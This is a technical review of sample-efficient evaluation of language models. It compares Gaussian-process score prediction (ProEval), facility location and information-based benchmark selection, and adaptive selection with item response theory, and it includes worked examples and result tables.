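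The tables don't include an estimate made with no runs, which would be the earlier models' average score. Without it, readers can't tell how much the 7 to 20 runs improved the estimates. For ToxicChat the improvement may have been very small, since the estimator was within 0.1 points of the truth on average over five random draws.

The claim of 8 to 65 times fewer prompts has a related weakness. It is based on how many runs were needed before the error first fell to one point or less, on four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score-based version often got there after one or two runs, so most of the saving comes from the prior. An estimate can also come close to the true score and then move away, and an evaluator who doesn't know that score could not have told when to stop. After the full 1% budget, three of these four estimates were off by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

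### An odd result for raw embeddings

Huang and colleagues also tried a harder setting, in which no earlier model had been scored on the benchmark. The raw-embedding kernel did better there than in the default setting, although they write that performance drops. It beat the random sample on six of the nine datasets, compared with two in the default setting, and its mean error fell from 10.6 to 7.1 points. Much of the remaining error came from DICES, where the kernel was off by 26 points. The tuned kernel's mean error was 7.3 points in both settings.

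Knowing the earlier scores probably didn't make the raw-embedding estimates worse. According to the description of the experiment, the default version takes its prior mean from earlier models. But a separate test of the raw-embedding kernel, with a neutral prior and no earlier scores, gave the same errors to three decimals on all seven datasets it shares with the main table. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

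The other models' results suggest that the main table is the one with the wrong description. For 12 of the other 15 models, the raw-embedding and score-based estimates have SVAMP errors within 0.1 points of each other, which is expected if both start from the same prior mean and seven runs barely change it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the raw-embedding error is 8.3 points and the score-based error is 0.5. If the raw-embedding estimates for this model started from a neutral prior, such as a 50% failure rate for every prompt, they would begin far from the truth on any benchmark where the model rarely fails. The raw-embedding results in the main table would then be unusually bad, and comparing them with the new-benchmark setting would not show whether earlier scores help.

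The quality of the embedding also matters. With 50 StrategyQA prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, four embedding models gave errors of 4.3, 6.5, 8.3 and 9.0 points. The typical error for a random sample of 50 from this pool is at most about 5.6 points, whatever the true score. Three of the four embedding models therefore did worse than expected from random sampling, although each number comes from a single run.

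Adding the target model's written reasoning to the embedding looked more promising. Blending separate embeddings of the question and the reasoning lowered the mean error over seven datasets from 9.4 to 6.5 points, but embedding them as one text raised it to 11.9. Using this method over the whole pool requires running the target model on every prompt to get its reasoning, so it saves money only when grading the answers is the expensive part.

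Huang and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process classifier, which treats scores as right or wrong rather than as values with Gaussian noise. Its errors were 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP. The more realistic noise model gave no clear benefit, perhaps because its posterior has no exact formula and must be approximated, which adds error. Huang and colleagues call for more investigation before drawing conclusions.

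### When the earlier models are unlike the target

An earlier model helps only if it tends to fail on the same prompts as the target. Huang and colleagues therefore cluster models by their scores on other benchmarks and build the kernel from the models in the target's cluster. When they skipped this step and built the prior from one poorly matched model, the errors were much larger, above 10 points with Gemma 3 12B as the source and above 7 with GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 3 Pro. A well-matched pair, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave errors below 1 point.

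They also report that a bad pair of source models can raise the error on GSM8K by a factor of up to 100. That ratio overstates the usual risk. Fifteen possible source models make 105 pairs, and the best of 105 estimates will be almost exactly right by chance, so any other pair looks far worse in comparison. A single mismatched source model also has less influence when there are many. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mean error was 1.9 points with every available source model and 1.5 after filtering.

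The danger is greater when the target model itself is unusual. Clustering on SVAMP marked Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 32B as outliers. These are the mean errors in points when each was the target, using greedy prompts and the score-based kernel:

| Target model | Random sample | Earlier scores, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.9 | 1.6 |

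The method gave no real advantage for two of the outliers but worked very well for the third, so the clustering is an imperfect warning. The worst case was Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where the score-based estimate was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the random sample and 1.4 for raw embeddings.

A large error like this can persist through many runs. If the earlier models pass nearly every prompt, their scores hardly vary, so the kernel assigns those prompts almost no variance. The update then treats the target's failures as noise and barely changes the estimate. The evaluator can catch this by comparing predicted and observed failures on the chosen prompts. If the Gaussian process predicted one failure in 13 runs and there were six, the evaluator should discard the prior and draw a random sample.

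### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and has bounded error. Both results assume that the score functions of the earlier models and the target are independent draws from the same Gaussian process. Models from one company are trained on much of the same data, so their score functions are unlikely to be independent. An unusual target's score function may also come from a different distribution.

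ProEval's estimate is also unbiased only in a special sense. Under the theorem, its average over the sets of earlier models that could have been collected equals the posterior mean of the average score, computed with the true prior mean and kernel. That posterior mean can still differ from the target's actual score. The average score on a random sample of prompts is unbiased in a stronger sense, because it is an unbiased estimate of any particular target's actual score and requires no assumption about other models.

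The bound limits how far the estimate can be from the same ideal answer. For M prompts in the pool, t runs and N earlier models, it says that with probability 1 − δ the difference is below

√( 4M [t + 1 + 2√(t ln(4M/δ)) + 2 ln(4M/δ) − 2/N] / [(N − t − 2) δ] ) × √(κ + σ²),

where κ is the largest value of the kernel and σ² the noise variance. The term N − t − 2 must be positive, so there must be at least three more earlier models than runs. With 15 runs, the bound needs at least 18 earlier models. The experiment had at most 15, so the bound doesn't apply to most of its datasets.

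The bound does apply to SVAMP, with M = 700, t = 7 and N = 15. For a confidence of 95% and a total variance κ + σ² of 0.04, it is about 133, which is uninformative because the average score must lie between 0 and 1. Lowering it to five percentage points would take about 42 million earlier models. The evidence for ProEval therefore comes from its experiments.

### Uncertainty that vanishes too early

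A score-based kernel from N earlier models has rank at most N − 1, because it is built from each model's deviations from the average model, and these N lists of deviations sum to zero. The kernel only allows score functions that equal the average plus a weighted sum of these deviations, which leaves at most N − 1 unknown numbers. Without noise, N − 1 well-chosen runs determine all of them, and the posterior variance is then zero across the pool, even if thousands of prompts have not been run.

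With two earlier models, P and Q, a single run can reduce the stated uncertainty to zero. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, both models pass 550, both fail 150, only P passes 250 and only Q passes 50, so P scores 80% and Q scores 60%. The evaluator runs the target on one prompt that P passed and Q failed. If the target passes, the posterior mean for each of the other 999 prompts equals P's result, and the estimated score is 80%. If it fails, the estimate is 60%. In either case, the target's true score could be 72% or 95%.

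Noise slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it. In the example, each prompt on which P and Q disagree has a prior variance of 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.16, that variance falls to 0.12 after one run on such a prompt and to 0.016 after ten.

ProEval's results seem to include an extreme case. On DICES, for four of the target models, the score-based estimator had the same error to three decimals for the greedy list and all five random draws. Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 didn't change the error either. This would happen if the filter had left only one source model, or several that agreed on every prompt, because the kernel would then be zero everywhere and the target's answers couldn't change the estimate. The errors for these four models ranged from 4.1 to 11.7 points.

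The rank limit can also hide a weakness that no earlier model had. If every earlier model passes a prompt, that prompt's variance and its covariance with every other prompt are zero. Running it has no value under the criterion, so greedy selection won't choose it while any other prompt offers a gain. If the target's new weakness is confined to such prompts, ProEval's score estimate won't reflect it.

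Evaluators can reduce the problem by adding terms to the kernel:

- **A constant added to every entry** allows the target to be better or worse than the earlier models across the whole pool. A constant of 0.0025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in the overall level.
- **An extra variance for each prompt** allows for quirks that no earlier model has shown. It restores full rank, but independent quirks add little uncertainty to the average.
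- **A small embedding kernel** allows the target to have a new weakness on a group of similar prompts.

The sizes of these terms are guesses unless the evaluator checks them on models that were not used to estimate the covariance, but an honest guess is still better than a standard deviation of zero.

### Selecting capabilities instead of prompts

BoCoEL, an open-source Python library, also embeds the items of an existing benchmark and uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which ones to run next. Bayesian optimisation usually searches for the highest or lowest value of a function, so an evaluator who wants an average needs a selection rule that spreads the runs out.

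Active learning for Capability Evaluation (ACE), by Afkanpour and colleagues, selects whole capabilities. OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and the 78 capabilities mentioned earlier, then wrote and checked 8,529 problems, 80 to 120 per capability. Because ACE models the average score on each capability, every selection requires about 109 runs, but the result is a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

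The researchers compared two of the selection rules described earlier, picking the point with the largest posterior variance and picking the point that most reduces total variance. They began with a made-up function of one variable, a decaying wave, and 32 noisy candidate points. Over 200 repetitions, the total-variance rule lowered prediction error and posterior uncertainty faster.

For the mathematics test, the 78 capabilities were split into two halves. The Gaussian process started with o3-mini's scores on two random capabilities from one half, added more from that half by one of the two rules, and predicted the scores in the other half. The prediction error fell at a similar rate under both rules, but total variance reduction lowered the posterior uncertainty faster. Other target models gave similar results. Total variance reduction chooses points to lower posterior variance, so the faster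 drop in uncertainty is weak evidence of better accuracy.

These experiments compare the two rules with each other but not with random selection, so they can't show that choosing capabilities with a Gaussian process beats choosing them at random. An evaluator needs that comparison before adopting the method.

Selecting whole capabilities can also be inefficient for estimating an overall average. Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall and its true accuracy varies between capabilities with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the evaluator draws 10 of the 78 capabilities at random and runs 109 problems on each, the standard error is about 3.2 points. Running 14 problems on every capability uses about the same number of problems and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A good Gaussian process would narrow this gap by predicting accuracy on the untested capabilities, but its predictions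 would have to be very accurate to close the gap.

Automatic problem checking can also distort the scores. Afkanpour and colleagues inspected 180 problems by hand and found eight with wrong reference solutions. The checker caught seven of these but also rejected 14 problems whose solutions were correct. If the rejected problems tend to be harder, the remaining test will make models look better than they are, and no selection rule can correct for this because those problems are no longer in the pool.

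## Is it better to select for information or for coverage?

Selecting for coverage has usually worked better than selecting for information when the aim is to predict scores on evaluations that nobody has run. The best evidence comes from Smola, who selected whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. There is less evidence on selecting prompts, and it doesn't settle whether coverage beats a random sample drawn from every benchmark.

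### Two coverage criteria

Facility location takes its name from the problem of opening a few facilities so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are all the benchmarks, and the facilities are the ones the evaluator runs. For a selected set S,

F(S) = Σⱼ max over i in S of max(rᵢⱼ, 0),

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks i and j across earlier models. Each benchmark j is credited with its best match in S, and a selected benchmark matches itself with a credit of 1.

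Explained variance instead lets the selected benchmarks make predictions together:

F(S) = Σⱼ R²(j | S),

where R²(j | S) is the share of the variance in benchmark j that a linear regression on the benchmarks in S explains. If we square the correlations in facility location, its value can never exceed the explained variance, because a regression on all of S predicts at least as well as a regression on the best single member.

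Smola compares these criteria with entropy and mutual information on an imaginary suite of seven benchmarks, to which we can add numbers:

- Three chemistry tests have correlations of 0.95 with one another.
- A translation test and a summarisation test are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the chemistry tests.
- A combined language score is a slightly noisy average of translation and summarisation. Its correlation is 0.69 with each of those two and 0.41 with each chemistry test.
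- A spelling test is uncorrelated with everything else.

Facility location picks a chemistry test first, because its gain of 1 + 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.41 = 3.91 is higher than the combined score's 3.62. The combined score comes second, adding 1.37 by raising its own credit from 0.41 to 1 and the credit of translation and summarisation from 0.3 to 0.69 each. The spelling test comes third and adds 1. Explained variance gives the same list.

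The entropy criterion can't determine a first pick, because all seven standardised scores have the same variance. If it starts with a chemistry test, it adds the spelling test next, because chemistry scores don't predict spelling scores. The mutual information criterion picks the combined score first, because the other benchmarks predict 95% of its variance. It then adds two chemistry tests, although the gain from the second is almost zero.

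| Criterion | Three picks | Variance explained in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location, explained variance | Chemistry, combined score, spelling | 69% |
| Entropy | Chemistry, spelling, translation | 61% |
| Mutual information | Combined score, chemistry, chemistry | 47% |

### Trace and determinant

After the evaluator has run the benchmarks in S, the prediction errors on the remaining ones have a covariance matrix C, the residual covariance, whose trace is the total expected squared error. With N benchmarks, each standardised to a variance of 1,

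explained variance = N − trace(C).

If the evaluator runs n of the N benchmarks, the expected R² on the rest is (explained variance − n)/(N − n). For a fixed n, maximising explained variance therefore minimises expected squared error, provided the correlations are right, even if the scores aren't Gaussian. Explained variance here is the total variance reduction from earlier, applied to standardised scores without noise.

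The information criteria depend on the determinant of C instead. Up to constant factors and terms that don't depend on the selection,

entropy = −log det C

mutual information = ½ log det(covariance of the unrun scores) − ½ log det C.

As in the earlier example with specialist graders, the entropy criterion depends only on proportional reductions in variance. Suppose two benchmarks remain and their errors are uncorrelated. Halving a variance of 0.02 raises the criterion as much as halving a variance of 0.5, but it reduces squared error by 0.01 instead of 0.25.

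### Seven selectors on eleven score matrices

Smola tested this on 11 score matrices built from public results. The four main ones are MMLU, MTEB, BenchPress and a matrix of 118 models and 114 benchmarks that he merged from nine leaderboards. MMLU has a score in every cell, while the merged matrix has scores in only 31% of its cells.

He divided the models into ten groups, used nine to estimate the correlations and choose the benchmarks, and predicted the scores of the models in the tenth. He repeated this for every group in five random divisions, which gave 50 splits. All the selectors used the same splits and the same linear predictor, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of benchmarks. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

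The comparison included the two coverage criteria, the two information criteria, random selection and two simple rules. "Hub" takes the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with the rest, ignoring overlap. "PCA" takes the benchmarks that best span the main directions in which scores vary. The table gives the mean R² with five benchmarks.

| Selector | MMLU | MTEB | Merged leaderboards | BenchPress |
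|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 | 0.053 |
| Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 | −0.085 |
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 | −0.059 |
| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 | −0.300 |
| Hub | 0.875 | 0.687 | 0.481 | 0.032 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 0.755 | 0.483 | 0.060 |
| Random | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 | 0.120 |

On MMLU the differences are reliable but small. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.28 standard deviations for facility location, 0.31 for mutual information and 0.33 for random selection. On the merged leaderboards both information criteria did worse than random selection. Facility location did significantly better than either of them, but its lead over random selection could be due to chance (95% interval −0.025 to 0.128).

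Smola made 32 comparisons across all 11 matrices and lists of three, five and ten benchmarks. Facility location significantly beat mutual information in 15, entropy in 15 and random selection in 16, and never did significantly worse than any of them. Explained variance significantly beat facility location in six, by at most 0.005. The comparisons are not independent, because three of the matrices contain the MMLU subjects and one is a later version of MTEB. Smola did not correct for multiple tests.

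On MMLU, facility location chose the same five subjects in every split. Between them, professional psychology and a miscellaneous category were the best matches for 48 of the other subjects, and elementary mathematics was the best match for four. The last two picks, college mathematics and abstract algebra, weren't the best match for any other subject, but were chosen because the earlier picks covered them worst. So facility location also starts to pick outliers once most of the suite is covered.

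Even the worst selector in the table reaches 0.875 on MMLU, because one direction accounts for most of the variation between models. Selection helps most when the budget is very small. On MTEB, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with a budget of one benchmark but only 0.023 with a budget of five.

### When the correlations are too poor

No selector significantly beat random selection on BenchPress at any list length. Too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for the correlations to be reliable. Estimating each correlation only from the models with scores on both benchmarks raised the R² of random selection from 0.120 to 0.230 and that of facility location from 0.053 to 0.291, though the change for facility location was not significant. Improving the correlation estimates may therefore help more on BenchPress than improving the selection criterion.

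A shortage of data had the same effect on the merged leaderboards. When Smola estimated the correlations from only a tenth of the models, facility location fell to 0.137 and random selection to 0.142. On MMLU, where a tenth of the models is still about 545, facility location kept an R² of 0.918.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), the researchers behind BenchPress, are more optimistic. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, they compiled a larger table of scores, covering 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores, and used this to predict the missing ones. According to Smola, they choose benchmarks greedily by how much each one reduces their method's prediction error. With Smola's linear predictor, this rule becomes greedy selection for explained variance.

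The best set of five benchmarks in the study was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which predicted scores on the other benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. A cheaper set had a median error of 4.55 points, although it shared only GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro with the best set.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the 3.93-point error, so the error for a new model would probably be larger. In a stricter test on 27 models, which used only data from before each model's release, predictions from five known scores had a median error of 4.83 points. The median also doesn't depend on the size of the worst misses, which dominate R². Both results on BenchPress can therefore be right, because most predictions may be close while a few are far off.

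### Why information did worse

After its first pick, the entropy criterion adds whichever benchmark is hardest to predict from those already selected, so it favours outliers like the riddle in the earlier example. On the merged leaderboards, going from one benchmark to five raised R² only from 0.490 to 0.503 for entropy, but from 0.317 to 0.614 for facility location.

Selecting by mutual information starts with the benchmark that all the others together predict best, even if that benchmark predicts the others poorly. On the merged leaderboards, this was usually the overall score from Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test that a language model grades. The other benchmarks seemed to explain 95% of its variance, but on its own it predicted them with an R² of only 0.170. Selecting by explained variance usually started with MMLU's astronomy subject, which predicted the other benchmarks with an R² of 0.533.

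The 95% figure is also hard to estimate because it depends on combinations of benchmark scores that hardly vary between models. A small sample of models with missing scores gives the least accurate estimates of these combinations. On the merged leaderboards, the least variable tenth of the combinations supplied 98% of the quantity that determines the first pick when selecting by mutual information, compared with 4% when selecting by explained variance.

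The information criteria also trailed on MMLU, where thousands of models have complete scores, so poor estimates can't be the whole explanation. Smola drew random sets of five benchmarks and checked how well each criterion's ranking of the sets matched their ranking by R². On MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.97 for explained variance, 0.81 for facility location, 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information. On the merged leaderboards, it was about 0.3 for both coverage criteria and roughly zero for both information criteria.

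Greedy selection didn't seriously limit coverage. In Smola's tests, the greedy sets of three came close to the best possible on average, and facility location reached at least 96% of the best value on every split of the four main matrices.

Facility location can favor a benchmark with many weak correlations over one with a few strong ones, which is why its first pick on the merged leaderboards reached only 0.317. Squaring the correlations gives the weak ones less weight, and doing so raised the result to 0.490. Late in the list, two benchmarks that are each other's best match can also tie, with exactly equal gains. Smola breaks such ties by explained variance, and on MTEB this decided at least one of the first ten picks in 46 of the 50 splits.

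### A recommendation that depended on rounding

The first version of Smola's paper, from May 2026, recommended mutual information because it beat entropy on short lists. The revised version withdraws that advice. Standardised benchmarks all have a variance of 1, so the entropy criterion gives them all the same value as a first pick. Tiny rounding errors in the software had broken this tie, so entropy's list started with an essentially arbitrary benchmark.

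The revision breaks ties by choosing the benchmark with the larger gain in explained variance. Entropy now selects the same first subject as explained variance. With one MMLU subject, entropy beats mutual information by 0.027 in R², and mutual information is ahead in none of the 50 splits. With more subjects, neither has a consistent advantage. Mutual information is significantly ahead in three of the 32 comparisons and entropy in seven.

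The new rule gives entropy selection an advantage by using a coverage criterion for the most important pick. Entropy selection still does worse than facility location on longer lists, which strengthens the case against it.

The old tie also affected *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study that helped prompt the change. It tested facility location against the first version's criteria on MMLU and MTEB. With one MMLU subject, facility location had an R² of 0.859 and entropy had 0.526, but most of that gap comes from entropy's arbitrary first pick. The comparison with mutual information is more informative because mutual information has no such tie. With five subjects, facility location reached 0.918 and mutual information 0.906, almost the same as in Smola's revision.

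### New models and new kinds of test

The evaluator will usually apply the list to models that didn't exist when it was made. Smola therefore chose five benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. On HELM Lite, a smaller version of Stanford's benchmark, facility location had an R² of 0.718, compared with 0.581 for explained variance, 0.509 for mutual information and 0.382 for random selection.

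Part of that accuracy came from detecting that the new models were generally better. When Smola measured errors against the new models' own average, facility location fell to 0.371 and explained variance to 0.316. On two other leaderboards, the coverage criteria performed similarly and mutual information again did worse. On a fourth dataset, from the research institute Epoch AI, the best selector changed with the cutoff date. Each of these results comes from a single split by date, so they are weaker evidence than the results from the 50 splits.

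New types of benchmark are harder to predict. Smola removed one type of MTEB task at a time, chose five benchmarks from the rest, and predicted the missing type. Facility location did no better than random selection. It improved by 0.040 when the missing tasks counted towards coverage, even though the selector still couldn't choose them. An evaluator who adds a new type of test should therefore include it in the coverage sum as soon as a few models have scores on it.

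### Selecting prompts by their text

Yao and colleagues applied facility location to individual prompts. They ran 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks covering agentic tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. They selected between 70 and 200 prompts without a score matrix, using embeddings of each prompt together with its reference answer or other grading information where available.

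The similarity between two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, with negative values set to zero. If every pair keeps its similarity, the criterion saturates. One central prompt is somewhat similar to nearly everything, so it collects most of the attainable value and the later gains are tiny. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only the largest similarities for each prompt. With N prompts in the pool and a budget of n, they keep

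α × N/n

similarities per prompt, rounded up, and set the rest to zero. For a budget of 100 and α = 1, each prompt keeps 615. If α is too small, each pick covers only a handful of prompts and the candidates all look about equally good. If it is too large, the criterion saturates again. They also set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero.

Yao and colleagues tuned α on models' scores, although they call the method "evaluation-unsupervised". In each of three rounds, they chose the value that gave the smallest errors on 12 models and then tested it on the other six. Measuring those errors requires running the 12 models on the whole suite, which takes more than 700,000 runs. An evaluator with a new suite would have to do such runs or use a value of α from elsewhere.

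The baselines were random selection and twelve other methods. Six of the twelve apply information criteria to embeddings, maximising a log-determinant or the matching form of mutual information. The table gives errors as a percentage of the true score. The overall error compares averages over the benchmarks, so mistakes on different benchmarks can cancel. The capability error is the average of the separate errors for the five areas.

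| Method | Capability, 80 prompts | Overall, 80 prompts | Capability, 200 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Entropy, centred embeddings | 26.6 | 7.7 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Mutual information, dot products | 24.4 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Nearest prompts to cluster centres | 25.4 | 8.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
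| Random | 21.3 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.9 |

Facility location had the lowest capability error at both budgets. At 200 prompts, a version of mutual information had the lowest overall error, but its capability error was nearly twice as high, so its errors in different areas must have partly cancelled out. Entropy with centred embeddings came closest to facility location over the full range of budgets. Other versions of entropy did much worse, and Yao and colleagues suggest that these versions took too many prompts from a single benchmark.

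The random baseline is weaker than it needs to be. Every benchmark counts equally in the overall score, but MMLU and MMLU-Pro supply 42% of the prompts, while three mathematics competitions have only 30 prompts each. A uniform draw of 80 prompts would miss about 16 of the 35 benchmarks on average. An alternative is to split the budget evenly among the benchmarks and draw at random within each.

Yao and colleagues don't compare facility location with a random sample split evenly across benchmarks, but we can estimate the difference. If a model averages 65% over the benchmarks, the random sample's overall error is typically at most about 6.7% with 80 prompts and 4.2% with 200. Facility location's error was 5.0% with 80 prompts and 5.3% with 200, so it may be slightly better at the smallest budgets and worse at the largest. Facility location still beat the random baseline when prompts could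 match across benchmarks, so keeping the benchmarks separate doesn't fully explain its advantage.

One reason facility location's overall error doesn't fall between 80 and 200 prompts may be how the scores are averaged. Within each benchmark, every selected prompt gets the same weight, however many prompts it represents. Suppose a benchmark has 900 similar easy questions and 100 similar hard ones, and a model passes only the easy ones. Facility location may pick one of each, giving an estimated score of 50% instead of 90%. Weighting each pick by the number of prompts it represents would correct this.

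Yao and colleagues also tried facility location with embeddings learned from earlier models' answers. With 80 prompts, the overall error was 14.1%, compared with 5.0% with text embeddings. This seems to contradict the ProEval results, where earlier scores were far more useful than text, but ProEval also uses those scores to predict the score on every prompt it doesn't run, whereas here the earlier answers only guide the choice of prompts. The prompt pool here also spans 35 benchmarks, and text embeddings are good at telling topics apart.

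### Coverage when the aim is a better instruction

Evaluation prompts can also guide a search for better instructions, but coverage has a weaker record there. Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, selected questions for this purpose with a family of methods called SESS. One language model proposed instructions, and another answered the selected questions under each instruction. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring instruction on the full test set.

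Averaged over three benchmarks and two budgets, choosing questions by pure facility location gave an accuracy of 64.6%, below the 66.0% for random questions. Choosing the questions on which the answering model reported the least confidence gave 67.6%, and facility location with extra weight on hard questions gave 67.1%. The starting instruction, without any search, scored 62.0%.

A question that the model passes under every instruction can't separate good instructions from bad ones, however many similar questions it represents. This would explain why difficulty helped here, while choosing the hardest prompts gave very poor score estimates. The evidence is limited because Nian and colleagues repeated each experiment only twice, with one pair of models. They also kept all the similarities between questions, which can cause the saturation that Yao and colleagues describe. A sparser version of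 facility location might therefore do better.

### When information is the better aim

The case for coverage assumes that the evaluator wants small squared errors on a known list of items. Someone deciding whether to add a new benchmark to a suite needs to know instead whether it measures anything the existing benchmarks miss. Smola notes that a benchmark adds information when the others jointly predict it poorly, which is how the entropy criterion ranks candidates. In the imaginary suite, the spelling test doesn't help predict scores on any other benchmark, but running it is the only way to learn how well a model spells.

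The same preference can reveal benchmarks with suspicious scores. Smola simulated leaked test questions by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of its range. On MTEB, entropy selection then included that benchmark in its first five picks in 90% of the trials, because the inflated scores no longer followed those on the other benchmarks. The coverage criteria never picked it that early. Picking it is a mistake when the goal is to predict other scores, but it is useful to an auditor looking for contamination.

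Mutual information also has the technical advantage of not depending on the units of the scores. Explained variance adds up squared errors, so the evaluator must first decide how an error on one benchmark compares with an error on another. Standardising the scores treats one standard deviation as equally important on every benchmark, which may be wrong if one measures dangerous capabilities and another measures trivia. If the evaluator can state the relative importance of each benchmark, weighting each benchmark's term in the sum accordingly solves the problem and preserves the guarantee for facility location.

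An evaluator can also combine the two aims by putting novel or mandatory benchmarks on the list first and filling the remaining places with facility location. Facility location still has diminishing gains when the list starts with fixed items, so the greedy guarantee applies to the value that the later picks add.

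## When should the choice depend on the answers so far?

An evaluator should adapt the list of prompts when an answer changes which scores are uncertain. Under a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and constant noise, answers change the predictions but not their uncertainties, so adapting has no benefit. Real evaluations often don't meet these conditions. In published tests, adapting has helped most with tracking a model through training and finding the best of several models. For estimating one average score, most of the improvement comes from predicting scores on the prompts that weren't run, and adaptive choice adds less.

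### Departures from the Gaussian case

The simplest case where the choice should depend on earlier answers is when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 questions in order of difficulty, and the target model passes every question up to some cutoff and fails every harder one. There are 1,001 possible cutoffs. Running 10 evenly spaced questions chosen in advance narrows these to about 91, but an evaluator who always runs the middle question of the remaining range finds the exact cutoff within 10 runs.

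The choice of prompts should also depend on the answers while the evaluator is still learning the kernel. Suppose the evaluator thinks the scores on two tax-law prompts are equally likely to have a correlation of 0.9 or 0. Each score has a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. If both scores come out one unit above their means, the probability of the high correlation rises to 72%. If one is a unit above and the other a unit below, it falls to 3%. In the second case, the evaluator should run more tax prompts, because a score on one reveals little about the others.

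Krause and Guestrin, in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, bound how much a sequential strategy can gain over a fixed list when the kernel's parameters are unknown. They propose exploring until the parameters are approximately known, then choosing the remaining observations much as one would with a fixed kernel. For an evaluator, this means choosing the early prompts based on the answers so far, then running the rest in parallel.

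The evaluator's goal can also make the choice of prompts depend on the answers so far. If the goal is to find the best of five models and the early answers rule out three, only prompts that separate the remaining two are still useful.

### Greedy selection when the plan can change

A policy is a rule that takes the answers so far and returns the next prompt. Let f be the value of a set of prompts together with their answers, and let ψ be the answers so far. The gain from a prompt x is now an expectation:

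Δ(x | ψ) = expected increase in f from running x, given ψ.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) calls f adaptive monotone if this gain is never negative, and adaptive submodular if the gain from x never rises as more answers come in, that is, if Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ. Under both conditions, the greedy policy's expected value after n runs is at least 63% of the best possible policy's. If the evaluator can only find prompts with half the largest available gain, the guarantee drops to 39%. Lazy evaluation still works, and it made greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor problems.

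Both conditions hold for facility location when agent tasks sometimes crash without a score, provided that the crashes are independent of one another and only completed tasks count. After a crash, the greedy policy can run a similar task to cover the same part of the pool, which a fixed list can't do.

Information gain generally fails the second condition. Suppose 95% of models are strong and pass each question in a set with probability 0.9, while the rest are weak and pass with probability 0.1. The first question gives 0.08 nats of information about which kind the target is. If the target fails it, the next question gives 0.33 nats, because the evaluator is now much less sure that the model is strong. The gain shrinks on average over the possible answers, but adaptive submodularity requires it to shrink after every answer. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't cover adaptive information gain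 in general. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) points out that the best sequence sometimes has modest gains early to make larger ones possible later. Greedy selection never makes this trade because it always picks the question with the largest immediate gain.

Greedy selection can also waste runs on details that don't affect the decision. Suppose a model has exactly one of 100 equally likely weaknesses, each with its own test prompt, and only weakness 100 would block a release. Running prompt 100 is enough to make the decision. But an evaluator trying to identify the weakness would find all 100 prompts equally informative and may need about 50 runs. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) use this construction in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* and show that measuring only information about the decision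 doesn't solve the problem in general. Some prompts are useful only in combination, and greedy selection by information gain can then need far more runs than the best policy.

Their alternative draws a line between every two possibilities that call for different decisions, and weights each line by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line when it rules out at least one of the possibilities it connects. In the example, the answer to prompt 100 cuts all 99 lines, while the answer to any other prompt cuts about two on average. The total weight cut is adaptive submodular, and the greedy policy's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the best policy's, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. With 100 equally likely weaknesses, that factor is about 10.

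### Item response theory

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual alternative to a Gaussian process is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ passes an item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

An item's difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing it. Its discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The evaluator estimates a and b for every item from earlier models' answers, then holds them fixed and estimates the target model's ability θ.

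The Fisher information measures how much an item contributes to the precision of the ability estimate:

I = a² P(1 − P).

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the items' total information. An item is most informative when its difficulty equals the model's ability θ, where its information is a²/4 and a is the item's discrimination. Since we estimate θ from the model's answers, the best next item depends on the answers so far.

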